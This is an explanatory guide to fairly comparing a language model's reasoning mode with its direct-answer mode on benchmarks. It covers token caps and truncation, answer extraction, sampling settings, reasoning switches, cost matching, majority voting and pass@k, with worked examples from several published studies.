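# Comparing a language model's reasoning and direct-answer modes fairly

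## What is compared, and what can distort the result

A large language model is a program that continues text, and many current models can answer a question in two ways. In direct-answer mode, the model replies at once, though the reply may show some working. In reasoning mode, which vendors also call thinking or extended thinking, the same model writes out some reasoning before answering. Reasoning mode usually takes longer and costs more, so people who build or buy AI systems want to know what they gain from it. Evaluators try to measure the gain by running both modes on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, and subtracting one score from the other.

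The meaning of the score gap between the two modes depends on how long each mode may run, how a program finds the answers in the output, and how much of the gap is due to luck. Conventions for these choices are still new. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US standards institute NIST described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

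### Tokens, traces and caps

Language models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. A model generates tokens one at a time, and each takes another step of computation, so evaluators commonly use the token count as a measure of compute. The count depends on the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that its newer tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens from the same text than the one its older models used. Token counts are therefore a good way to compare the compute used by two modes of one model, but a poor way to compare different models.

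The reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its final answer, usually inside marked tags. Some providers hide it from the user. A token cap is the most tokens a run may generate. In many set-ups, a single cap covers both the trace and the answer, so a long trace can reach the cap before any answer appears. A run stopped by its cap is a truncated run, and one that the model ends by itself within the cap is a natural completion. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often truncation happens to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark. Under a cap of 256 tokens, 98.6% of the reasoning runs were truncated, while 88.8% of the direct-answer runs were natural completions.

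A model may use far fewer reasoning tokens than its cap allows. *TimeStampEval* (2025), a test of text search, gave Google's Flash 2.5 model caps from 1,000 to 20,000 reasoning tokens. The model typically used 600 to 850 whatever the cap, so treating the largest cap as the number of tokens used would overstate usage by a factor of more than twenty.

### From output to score

To score a model on a benchmark, the evaluator's program sends it a prompt containing each question. The model generates text until it finishes or reaches the length cap. A rule or a second program then finds the final answer in that text (answer extraction) and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions marked correct.

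How answers are extracted often matters in reasoning mode. The extractor that Nie and colleagues used on GSM8K first looked for an answer in a box, then for the benchmark's own answer marker, then for the words "Final answer:". If all three failed, it took the last number in the output. This last rule is a form of answer recovery, which means extra help in getting an answer from output that lacks a clear one. It can pick up a correct answer that the model never formally stated, or a stray number from the middle of a calculation.

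Other tasks need other grading methods. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade answers to general-knowledge questions, because correct answers came in too many forms for exact matching. It used programs to check the puzzles. The maze program follows the proposed path and compares its length with that of the shortest possible path.

### How one model came to have two modes

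The written-out reasoning began as a prompting trick. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples, with their intermediate steps, before the question. With eight such examples and no change to the model itself, Google's PaLM 540B set a new record on GSM8K.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that the company had trained by reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before responding. Users saw only a summary of this trace. The announcement reported that o1 scored 74% on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong high-school students, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 12%. But o1 was a different model from GPT-4o, and it ran at its maximal compute setting unless the announcement noted otherwise, so the scores can't show how much of its advantage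 came from writing a trace.

A cleaner comparison became possible when both modes appeared in one model. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) introduced what the company called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Programmers could switch reasoning on or off and cap it at any number of tokens up to 128,000. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens in both modes and counted reasoning tokens as output, so longer reasoning cost more.

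By 2026, graded effort settings had largely replaced the on/off switch for reasoning. OpenAI lists settings that can run from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes levels from "low" to "max", and at any level a reasoning trace may appear for one request and not for the next. Claude Fable 5.1 has no off setting. Claude Opus 5 has one, but it does not work with the two highest effort settings, according to Amazon's AWS documentation page *Adaptive thinking*. Even the lowest setting may not turn reasoning off completely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), a comparison of five model families, used "minimal" as the instant setting for a Gemini model and cautioned that the model still does a little reasoning at that setting.

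### Three questions, three designs

Someone who asks whether reasoning mode is better may want to know which mode to deploy, whether reasoning itself causes a difference in results, or the most a model can do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, says that evaluators should always score outputs by the same criteria. How strictly they standardise the way models generate those outputs depends on what they want to learn.

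Someone choosing a mode for a product wants to know which one does better under the product's limit. The test should therefore use the product's real token cap or price, its real prompts, and its real handling of unfinished runs. The two modes need not use the same number of tokens. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a cap of 512 tokens and got 93.1% in direct-answer mode and 56.9% in reasoning mode. Reasoning mode matched direct-answer mode only at a cap of 2,048, where it used 744 tokens per question, compared with 153 for direct answers. Direct answers are the obvious choice for that model on those problems with a cap in that range.

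A researcher may instead want to know whether the reasoning itself improves the answers. This requires a controlled experiment with the same weights, question and answer extraction, and comparable compute. Compute matters because extra tokens can also improve answers in other ways. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Nie and colleagues took a majority vote over five direct answers and reached 76.6% accuracy with 2,685 tokens per problem. A single reasoning run capped at 4,096 tokens reached 71.0% with 2,567 tokens per problem. An evaluator who compared that run only with a single direct answer (68.6%, 684 tokens) would have attributed a 2.4-point gain to reasoning, even though voting gained 8 points with about the same number of tokens as the reasoning run.

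*S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tests models on images and video, varies the trace more directly. It samples one trace per question, cuts it after 0, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, closes it, and measures the model's answer probabilities at each cut. Any change between cuts therefore comes from including more of the same trace. For several models, though, the reasoning prompt with an empty trace scored 2.0 to 6.4 points below ordinary direct-answer mode. Neither condition included any reasoning, so the prompt format alone changed the score.

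Measuring the most a model can do needs a third design. Each mode should get the prompt and settings that suit it, and a cap high enough that nearly every run ends naturally. The International Network's guide recommends tuning those settings on different questions from those used for the final score. Aggarwal and colleagues left reasoning unconstrained on their hard problems, where Qwen3-8B scored 47.7% in reasoning mode with 13,858 tokens and 14.0% in direct-answer mode with 2,223. On their easy questions, the scores were 98.1% and 95.9%.

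The way the questions were chosen partly explains both gaps. Most of the hard tasks are in the benchmark because a small model with reasoning had beaten a much larger one without it by more than ten points. The easy general questions are there because a model had answered each of them correctly eight times out of eight. The figures show that reasoning can matter enormously or hardly at all, but they don't estimate its average value.

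Qwen3-8B does far better without reasoning in one paper and far better with it in another. These results do not contradict each other, because the first paper tested easy arithmetic with a tight cap on output length, while the second let the model reason at length on problems chosen because they require reasoning. *HyperThink* (2026), which trains models to answer without writing out their reasoning, avoids this confusion by testing its base model with unlimited reasoning as an upper bound, with reasoning cut off at a budget comparable to its own method's, and with direct answers.

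### Three distortions in one published comparison

A gap in scores between the two modes can mislead if one mode had more compute, if one had more help getting its answers recognised, or if the gap is due to chance. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), which presents a toolkit for testing models in multi-turn conversations, compares the two modes of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen-3.6-27B on seven benchmarks, with scores given as percentages. All three problems are worth checking for in this comparison.

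| Benchmark | Gemma, direct | Gemma, reasoning | Change | Qwen, direct | Qwen, reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (memory) | 66.36 | 67.91 | +1.55 | 66.80 | 69.08 | +2.28 |
| MathChat (mathematics) | 73.11 | 76.53 | +3.42 | 76.81 | 78.01 | +1.20 |
| MemoryCode (coding) | 44.91 | 45.83 | +0.92 | 26.39 | 22.09 | −4.30 |
| MT-Bench-101 (general chat) | 92.62 | 92.64 | +0.02 | 93.43 | 94.96 | +1.53 |
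| PersonaMem (personalisation) | 79.29 | 79.46 | +0.17 | 65.37 | 72.50 | +7.13 |
| Multi-IF (following instructions) | 74.95 | 73.48 | −1.47 | 67.21 | 51.46 | −15.75 |
| SafeDialBench (safety) | 51.64 | 55.21 | +3.57 | 61.29 | 76.06 | +14.77 |
| Average | 68.98 | 70.15 | +1.17 | 65.33 | 66.31 | +0.98 |

Reasoning mode comes out ahead in 11 of the 14 pairs, but it also used far more compute. Gemma averaged 344 tokens per reply in direct-answer mode and roughly 1,270 in reasoning mode, 3.7 times as many. Qwen averaged 372 and roughly 2,050, a 5.5-fold difference. Reasoning mode also had a higher cap of 4,096 tokens per turn, compared with 1,024 for direct-answer mode, except on MemoryCode, where both had 4,096. *UniDial-EvalKit* acknowledges this and presents the result as a trade-off between performance and cost, which is fair. The table shows a gain of about one point in average score for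 several times the output, but it doesn't show that reasoning is better than another use of the same tokens.

Giving both modes the smaller cap would not have solved the problem. *UniDial-EvalKit* limited every model in its main ranking to 1,024 tokens per turn, except on MemoryCode. Four of the five models that ran there only in reasoning mode scored between 25% and 34% on Multi-IF, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, in direct-answer mode, scored 75% and 65%. These are different models, and the fifth reasoning model, Qwen3-Max, scored 69%, so the cap can't be the only cause of the gap. But the gap is what one would expect if reasoning traces were using up tokens needed for the reply.

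Answer recovery can also distort the comparison. When the cap cuts a run off mid-trace, there may be no answer to extract, and the evaluator's fallback decides the score. Nie and colleagues report 56.9% for reasoning mode at 512 tokens, but this includes answers recovered by the last-number rule. Without the rule, the figure drops below 6%. Direct-answer mode finished 99.7% of its runs at that cap and hardly needed the rule, so the same fallback can add fifty points to one mode's score and almost nothing to the other's.

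Qwen's drop on Multi-IF may also be due to the output cap. *UniDial-EvalKit* attributes the drop to reasoning mode being worse at following strict instructions, and that may be right. But the toolkit scores each dialogue by its worst turn, and on this benchmark it feeds the model's own replies back into the conversation, so one reply truncated by the cap could ruin a whole dialogue's score. The share of truncated turns would help to distinguish the two explanations. Multi-IF has a large effect on the overall result, since Qwen's average gain from reasoning is 0.98 points with it included and 3.77 points over the other six benchmarks.

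The form of the output can matter this much even without truncation. In a separate pilot, the toolkit's developers tested Qwen with HippoRAG, a program that retrieves earlier parts of a conversation. Replacing only the prompt for the final answer raised the PersonaMem score from 22.58% to 74.36%.

Chance can also distort the result. A benchmark is a finite sample of questions, and a second run of the same test can give a different score. Nie and colleagues saw scores vary by about 5 points between types of hardware, even with random sampling switched off. Gemma's gain of 0.17 points on PersonaMem means that it got 468 dialogues out of 589 right instead of 467. The usual binomial formula gives each of those scores a 95% margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. *UniDial-EvalKit* reports a somewhat narrower interval for the direct run, 76.92 to 81.67, and none for the reasoning runs.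 Its comparison table marks the higher score in each pair as the superior setup, so a difference of one dialogue counts as a win for reasoning, as does the 0.02-point gain on MT-Bench-101.

Qwen's scores on SafeDialBench and Multi-IF swing by about 15 points each, in opposite directions. Sampling error can't explain swings that large, because the published intervals for the direct runs are only three to four points wide.

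## Setting up two modes that differ only in reasoning

To isolate the effect of reasoning, an evaluator would ideally run the same model on the same question with and without a reasoning trace, and change nothing else. No available way to turn reasoning off does exactly this, because it can also change the prompt, the form of the reply or the model's weights, and sometimes leaves part of the reasoning in place.

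### Ways to switch reasoning off

Developers usually turn a commercial model's reasoning on or off with a setting in the API, the interface through which programs send requests. Anthropic calls the off value "disabled" and OpenAI calls it "none". The weights stay the same, but outsiders can't see what else the provider changes, and turning reasoning off may make replies worse in ways that have little to do with reasoning. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5 with reasoning off occasionally writes a tool call (a request to run an outside program) as ordinary text, or leaves internal tags in its reply. Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer also asks for output in JSON, a structured data format. On a benchmark that uses tools, errors like these would appear as an advantage for reasoning mode.

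The evaluator can see how the switch works in an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Alibaba's Qwen3 models write their trace between an opening tag and a closing tag. If the evaluator sets `enable_thinking` to false, the chat template (the code that puts a question into the format the model expects) begins the reply with both tags and nothing between them, so the model goes straight to the answer. Qwen's model card, which NVIDIA reproduces in *Qwen3 8B Instruct*, calls this a "hard switch". Qwen trained these models on replies with an empty block. Other models may have had less training on this format, which could be one reason why several models in the *S1Arena-MM* tests did worse with an empty trace than in their ordinary direct-answer mode.

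Some models have no setting that turns reasoning off because their developers trained them only to reason. An experimental method called NoThinking skips the reasoning by prefilling the reply, which means writing its first words for the model. It fills the reasoning block with a sentence saying that the thinking is finished. A one-sentence trace is unlike anything these models normally produce, so the unusual input may partly explain any drop in accuracy. The method also works only on models that accept prefilled replies. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

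Asking the model not to reason is easier, but it changes the text of the prompt and the model may not comply. Qwen trained Qwen3 to treat `/no_think` in a message as a request not to reason. Anthropic suggests "Answer directly without deliberating." to developers who want less reasoning from Claude, and Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows a line like that. In Anthropic's tests, however, the line did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. Partial compliance would be worse for a comparison than none, because if a model ignores the request mainly on hard questions, its "direct" runs will contain reasoning where it helps most.

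The least controlled option is to compare separate checkpoints, or saved sets of weights. Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images, comes in Instruct and Thinking versions. Qwen also split its Qwen3 text models this way in July 2025, and says the Instruct version of that release supports only direct answers. The two versions were trained differently, so the gap between their scores reflects that training as well as the reasoning trace. For the 4B model, Marie (2026), in *Disable "Thinking," Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, describes a jump of nearly 30 points on the AIME mathematics exam from the first Qwen3 with reasoning off to the July Instruct version. Both count as direct-answer modes, so an evaluator who compared the same reasoning model with each would get estimates of the benefit of reasoning that differed by nearly 30 points.

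### Direct answers can contain reasoning

Marie attributes the jump to the newer model reasoning anyway. Given AIME-like problems, it writes thousands of tokens of self-questioning, hesitation and partial attempts before it answers, and several other recent Instruct models do the same. Turning reasoning off with a provider's switch may not prevent this either. Google Cloud says in *Thinking* that a reasoning budget of zero stops Gemini 2.5 Flash from returning thought content, but that "reasoning-style text might still be present" in the output. Even the hybrid Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off by its hard switch, averaged 2,223 tokens per reply on Aggarwal and colleagues' hard problems.

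The model may therefore still show working in direct-answer mode, so comparing it with reasoning mode measures only what a separate trace adds to that working. To measure the total effect of written reasoning, the evaluator needs an extra condition that prompts for the answer alone and caps the output at a few tokens. This condition is worth running on mathematics and logic, where the working shown in direct answers may provide most of the benefit of written reasoning.

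A model generates text from left to right, so written reasoning can improve an answer only if it comes before it. Asking for the answer first and an explanation afterwards is therefore close to an answer-only test, however long the explanation is.

The provider's token counts show how much a model wrote in each mode. For Claude, the evaluator subtracts the reasoning tokens from the total output tokens to get the length of the visible reply. In one of Anthropic's examples, the total is 348 and the reasoning accounts for 312, which leaves about 36 tokens of visible reply. OpenAI also includes reasoning in its output total and lists it separately. Google reports visible output and reasoning as separate figures, so the evaluator must add them to get the total. Counting the words in the displayed trace does not work for these providers because they display at most a summary of the reasoning.

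The next step is to compare the visible tokens with the length of a bare answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a direct reply of 2,000 tokens must be nearly all working or explanation. Token counts don't distinguish working from explanation, so it helps to read a sample of replies and note where the answer first appears. Reasoning mode can also produce visible working. In a Google Cloud example, a Gemini model uses 886 reasoning tokens on the equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0, then solves it by three methods in the visible reply. The whole exchange is 1,525 tokens, so the short question and the visible reply account for the other 639.

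Marie argues that accuracy on such benchmarks is increasingly misleading unless evaluators also report how many tokens each model generated. That seems right, and a comparison of modes should also list visible tokens in a separate column. If direct-answer mode produces 50 visible tokens per question in one study and 2,000 in another, the two studies have quite different baselines under the same name.

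### Sampling settings

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling settings determine how the program picks one. Lowering the temperature raises the chance of picking the most likely tokens. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Greedy decoding, equivalent to a temperature of 0, always picks the most likely token. Evaluators often prefer it because it should make runs repeatable.

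Greedy decoding is a poor choice for Qwen3 in reasoning mode. Qwen warns against it in capital letters on the Qwen3-32B model card, and explains in its documentation that it can cause "performance degradation and endless repetitions". A trace that keeps repeating itself will hit the token cap before it gives an answer. The warning applies only to reasoning mode, so using greedy decoding in both modes does not treat them equally. Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for reasoning, and a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for direct answers.

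Someone choosing a mode for a product, or measuring the most a model can do, should follow such recommendations. The choice is harder for a researcher who wants the effect of the trace alone, because different settings add a second difference between the modes, while shared settings may favour one of them. Qwen3's recommended values are close enough that it is sensible to run both modes under both sets. If the gap between the modes is about the same either way, the sampling settings don't explain it. If the gap changes, the evaluator should report both figures. This doubles the number of runs, but a subset of the questions may be enough to show whether the gap changes.

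The report should also give the actual values of the settings, because "recommended settings" is too vague. PhilippeEiffel, in *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, pointed out that two sections of the model card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B disagree. One recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks in direct-answer mode. A presence penalty makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, which could plausibly hurt a calculation that has to repeat the same numbers.

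Sometimes the evaluator can't choose the sampling settings. Anthropic requires a temperature of 1 when a Claude model uses extended thinking, its older form of reasoning mode, so Docker's agent tool ignores any other temperature while reasoning is on, without an error message. With this tool, an evaluator who set the temperature to 0 for the whole experiment would get 0 in direct-answer mode and 1 in reasoning mode. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

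### A worked case with five models

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Sai Sourabh Madur applied one design to several providers' reasoning switches. Madur asked five models for a two-way verdict on each of 100 moral dilemmas, three times per mode. Within each model family, Madur kept the checkpoint and prompt the same and changed only the reasoning setting. The table shows the settings, the average length of the traces, and how often the majority verdict differed between the modes.

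| Model | "Instant" setting | "Thinking" setting | Mean reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | reasoning field left out | budget of 1,024 tokens | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | effort "none" | effort "medium" | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | level "minimal" | level "low" | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | reasoning off | reasoning on | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | reasoning off | reasoning on | 2,639 | 9% |

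Reasoning barely changed how much the models agreed with one another. Madur measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and found 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 with reasoning. The models changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for their verdict in 9% to 19% of cases, more often than they changed the verdict itself.

Even the small percentages in the table may overstate the effect of reasoning. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed with one another on up to 7 of the 100 dilemmas. The majority verdict would probably have differed on a few dilemmas between two batches of instant runs too, and Madur does not report that baseline.

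Reasoning appeared to help on the 21 dilemmas where the models had disagreed in instant mode, as the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Madur calls this suggestive, since it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study. The result is also doubtful because selecting dilemmas with disagreement in instant mode includes some where the models disagreed only by chance, and a second instant run would probably have produced more agreement on a few of those. On the 79 unanimous dilemmas, agreement could only fall, and it did on four of them when the models reasoned.

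The settings limit what can be concluded from comparing the rows. Average reasoning length varied eighty-fold, and Claude used only 33 tokens of its 1,024-token budget, so its 1% may mean only that it hardly reasoned. Because Gemini can still reason a little at "minimal", its row compares very little reasoning with somewhat more. Madur meant to use each provider's lightest reasoning setting but ran GPT-5.5 at "medium", although OpenAI also offers "low" for that model. Qwen3.5 ran at temperature 0 in both modes, although Qwen had warned against temperature 0 for the reasoning mode of its earlier Qwen3. Comparing the two modes within a row is sounder because both use the same weights and prompt.

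### The controls available in late 2026

Madur ran the experiment in April 2026. By the end of the year, several of the newest models no longer allowed an off condition.

| Model | Can the user turn reasoning off? | How else can the user control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Effort levels |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the reply, at high effort or below | Effort levels |
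| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at high effort or below | Effort levels |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Token budget |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | Effort levels |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | Effort levels |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No | Levels "low", "medium" and "high" |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not fully | Levels from "minimal" to "high" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with a budget of 0 | Token budget up to 24,576 |

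The entry for GPT-6.1 Terra comes from OpenAI's model listing, and the one for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google's *กำลังคิด*, the Thai edition of its guide to reasoning. Off settings have also disappeared within product lines. Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts "minimal", but Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash return an error for it. Tinfoil, a company that hosts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, explains that they never had an off level because their format defines only low, medium and high.

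Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept token budgets, though Anthropic has deprecated them, and Opus 4.7 and all later numbered models reject them. Anthropic has replaced budgets with adaptive reasoning, in which the model decides for each request whether to reason and for how long. Google moved from budgets to levels with Gemini 3 but still accepts budgets for compatibility. Google Cloud calls its budgets soft limits, and a model can exceed them. The strict limits that remain, such as Anthropic's `max_tokens`, cover the reasoning trace and the visible reply together.

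With the leading models, an evaluator can usually compare less reasoning with more, but not reasoning with none. This is still useful if the report describes it as a comparison of two amounts of reasoning. Anthropic describes effort as controlling how much work Claude puts into the whole response, so lowering it may shorten the visible answer as well as the reasoning trace. If a model still has an off switch for reasoning, as Claude Opus 5 does, it is cleaner to hold effort at "high" in both modes and change only the switch. OpenAI's separate "pro" setting, which puts more model work into each request at any effort level, should also stay fixed.

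When reasoning is adaptive, Claude tends to skip the trace on simple questions at low effort. If the evaluator sorts runs by whether they contain a trace, the runs without one will include more of the easy questions, and reasoning may appear to lower scores. The evaluator should instead keep each run in its assigned group, whether or not it contains a trace. The share of runs with a trace is worth reporting alongside the scores.

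### Checking that the switch worked

A request that succeeds but runs in the wrong mode is worse than one that returns an error, because the evaluator may not notice the problem. AWS warns that a request with no reasoning field runs without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with reasoning on Sonnet 5. Madur's instant condition for Claude left the field out, which was correct for Sonnet 4.6. On Sonnet 5, the same script would use reasoning in both conditions.

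Intermediary services can also cause trouble. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, accepts a reasoning budget for Claude Opus 4.7 and ignores it. In *Gemini 3 Flash*, a thread on the hosting company Vercel's forum, a user reported setting reasoning to off and getting replies with no trace, but the usage figures still included reasoning tokens. The response times also suggested that the model was still reasoning.

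A missing reasoning trace doesn't mean that a model didn't reason, because many Claude models hide the trace's text by default. A better check is the reasoning-token count for each run, which should be zero in direct-answer mode. If it isn't, the evaluator should report the average count and call the condition "minimal reasoning". In tests with tools, the evaluator should switch reasoning on or off only between complete turns, because Anthropic's API silently disables reasoning for a request if the setting changes between a tool call and its result.

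Locally run models need further checks, as shown by one user's experience with vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. The user's thread on the vLLM forum, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored*, describes extracting data from document images with Qwen3.5-9B. Some pages sent the model into long loops of reasoning, so the user set a reasoning budget of 4,096 tokens within a total cap of 16,384. vLLM accepted the budget without reporting an error. The budget seemed to work in a first test on a single-pixel image, where the model finished reasoning after about 50 tokens.

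The user then ran the model on 23 real pages. On the two densest, it produced 53,685 and 36,849 characters but no valid JSON. A reply in the thread, apparently from the forum's automated assistant, said that version 0.18.0 does not enforce a budget passed this way but later versions do.

The single-pixel test could not have revealed the problem, because a 50-token trace would have ended by itself under any budget. A proper test uses a hard question and a budget far below what the model normally uses on it, and checks that the trace stops there. The user's log also recorded zero characters of reasoning for both failed pages, because the model had left out its reasoning tags and the logging program counted all the text as the reply. An evaluator who checked only the trace's length would have concluded that reasoning was off on those two pages, when it had actually run uncontrolled. Counting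 the visible tokens too, or reading one of the replies, would have exposed the error.

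## Deciding which cost to hold equal

Even when the switch works perfectly, reasoning mode usually generates several times as many tokens as direct-answer mode, so the evaluator has to decide which cost, if any, to hold equal before comparing scores.

A comparison can hold cost equal in four main ways. An equal token cap sets the same maximum for both modes, which suits a developer whose product already has such a limit. Equal tokens spent means both modes generate about the same amount of text on average, which suits a researcher who wants to know whether a reasoning trace is a better use of compute than the alternatives. Equal money suits a buyer with a fixed budget, and equal time suits anyone whose users are waiting for a reply. The choice can change which mode does better, even for the same model on the same benchmark.

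### Equal caps, unequal spending

An equal token cap is the easiest rule to apply because it takes a single setting. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) compares the two modes of 12 open-weight models at a default budget of 1,024 tokens, and counts a task as a win for one mode if that mode's average accuracy is more than 2 points higher. These results are useful to someone who has to work within 1,024 tokens. They don't show which mode makes better use of compute, because one mode may use nearly all of its tokens and the other only a few.

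A cap also gives little idea of how much a model reasoned, as *TimeStampEval* showed with Flash 2.5. With the better of two prompts, the model's accuracy was 96.1%, 96.1% and 93.9% under caps of 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 reasoning tokens. The amount of reasoning barely changed between these caps, so someone who plotted the scores against the cap might wrongly conclude that twenty times as much reasoning brought no benefit.

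Larger caps can go partly unused on harder problems too. In Nie and colleagues' pilot on 40 MATH-500 problems, a small DeepSeek reasoning model used 89% of a 1,024-token cap but only 57% of a 4,096-token cap.

Two studies with the same token cap may limit different things. Nie and colleagues cap the trace and the answer together, while *Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) caps only the trace and allows another 64 tokens for the answer.

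### One benchmark, two winners

The "coupling tax" in the title of Nie and colleagues' paper is the accuracy a model loses when its reasoning trace and answer share one cap. They measured it with three Qwen models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Their MATH-500 results for Qwen3-8B also show that the better-scoring mode can depend on the matching rule.

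| Method | Cap per run | Tokens spent per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 4,096 | 684 | 68.6% |
| One reasoning run | 4,096 | 2,567 | 71.0% |
| Vote over three direct answers | 512 | 1,182 | 55.8% |
| Vote over five direct answers | 512 | 1,970 | 57.0% |
| Vote over five direct answers | 1,024 | 2,685 | 76.6% |

Reasoning leads by 2.4 points under an equal cap, a gap small enough to need a significance test. When both methods use about the same number of tokens, reasoning scores 5.6 points lower than the best five-answer vote.

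The caps are no longer equal in the second comparison, since five answers of up to 1,024 tokens each could total 5,120, more than the reasoning run was allowed. An evaluator can rarely match both the cap and the number of tokens used, because the two modes naturally produce outputs of different lengths.

Matching the number of tokens used doesn't settle how the direct-answer mode should use them. The five-answer vote with a cap of 512 tokens scored 57.0%, well below a single direct answer with a higher cap, even though it used nearly three times as many tokens. This is probably because the lower cap cut answers off. In a separate set of runs, 43% of direct answers ended naturally within 512 tokens, compared with 76% within 1,024.

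An evaluator who tried only the 512-token vote would have concluded that reasoning was the better use of compute, but trying many arrangements and reporting the best would have given direct-answer mode an unfair advantage. It is better to choose the arrangement using separate questions, and to try different arrangements for reasoning mode too. These could include voting over reasoning runs, although each trace would have to be short at this level of compute, and Nie and colleagues expect little benefit from voting over truncated traces.

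Methods that use the same number of tokens on average can also differ in how many they use on individual questions. Five-answer voting makes five attempts at every problem, however easy. Reasoning mode makes one attempt, and Nie and colleagues found that its traces were longer on harder problems. Comparing token counts at each difficulty level would show these differences.

### Majority voting and pass@k

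In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a program asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common final answer. The runs need random sampling, since greedy decoding should produce the same answer every time. Voting helps when correct runs give the same answer and the mistakes are scattered. A real product can use it because it needs no answer key, but the answers must be short enough for a program to compare, which makes voting hard to use for essays or code.

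Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it, an evaluator generates n attempts at a question and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of sets of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain no correct answer. If 3 out of 10 attempts are correct, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. Pass@1 is 30%, the accuracy of a single attempt.

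Pass@5 and majority voting can produce very different results from the same attempts. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. Five attempts will include the correct answer 92% of the time, which is the model's pass@5 score. The majority answer will be correct only 32% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt.

Comparing pass@k in direct-answer mode with a single reasoning run is fair only where users would have a program that can identify the correct attempt. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can do this for theorem proving, and good tests can often do it for code. For most other benchmark questions, only the evaluator has the answer key, so the comparison would give direct-answer mode help that no user could have.

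Multiple-choice questions make the problem worse. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five tries. *INFUSER* (2026), which studies how models can improve their own reasoning, leaves purely multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for this reason.

Large values of k are also hard to interpret. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, the pass@k score approaches the share of questions the model has a nonzero chance of answering correctly. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a k between 2 and 32 to measure reasoning rather than repeated guessing.

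### The NoThinking experiments

Ma, He and colleagues (2025) introduced the NoThinking method, described in the previous section, in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, and made an early comparison at matched budgets. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which DeepSeek trained on data generated by its R1 reasoning model. They tested it on four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench), the LiveCodeBench coding test, and two formal theorem-proving benchmarks, MiniF2F and ProofNet.

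NoThinking removes the reasoning trace, but the model still works through the problem in its answer. On one AIME problem that the paper prints in full, the ordinary reasoning run used 6,099 tokens and the NoThinking run used 373, much of it for a worked solution. The two runs also had different prompts, one asking the model to think carefully and the other asking it to answer without thinking.

When Ma and colleagues left the length of both modes free, NoThinking matched ordinary reasoning on the two theorem-proving benchmarks while using 3.3 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. On the other five benchmarks, it was less accurate on a single attempt. The gap narrowed with more attempts, and NoThinking caught up at the largest number tested on each benchmark, still using 2.0 to 5.1 times fewer tokens per attempt. NoThinking also clearly beat Qwen-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with the same architecture,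 on both AIME exams and on LiveCodeBench. Training a model to reason therefore seems to help even when the model skips the reasoning trace.

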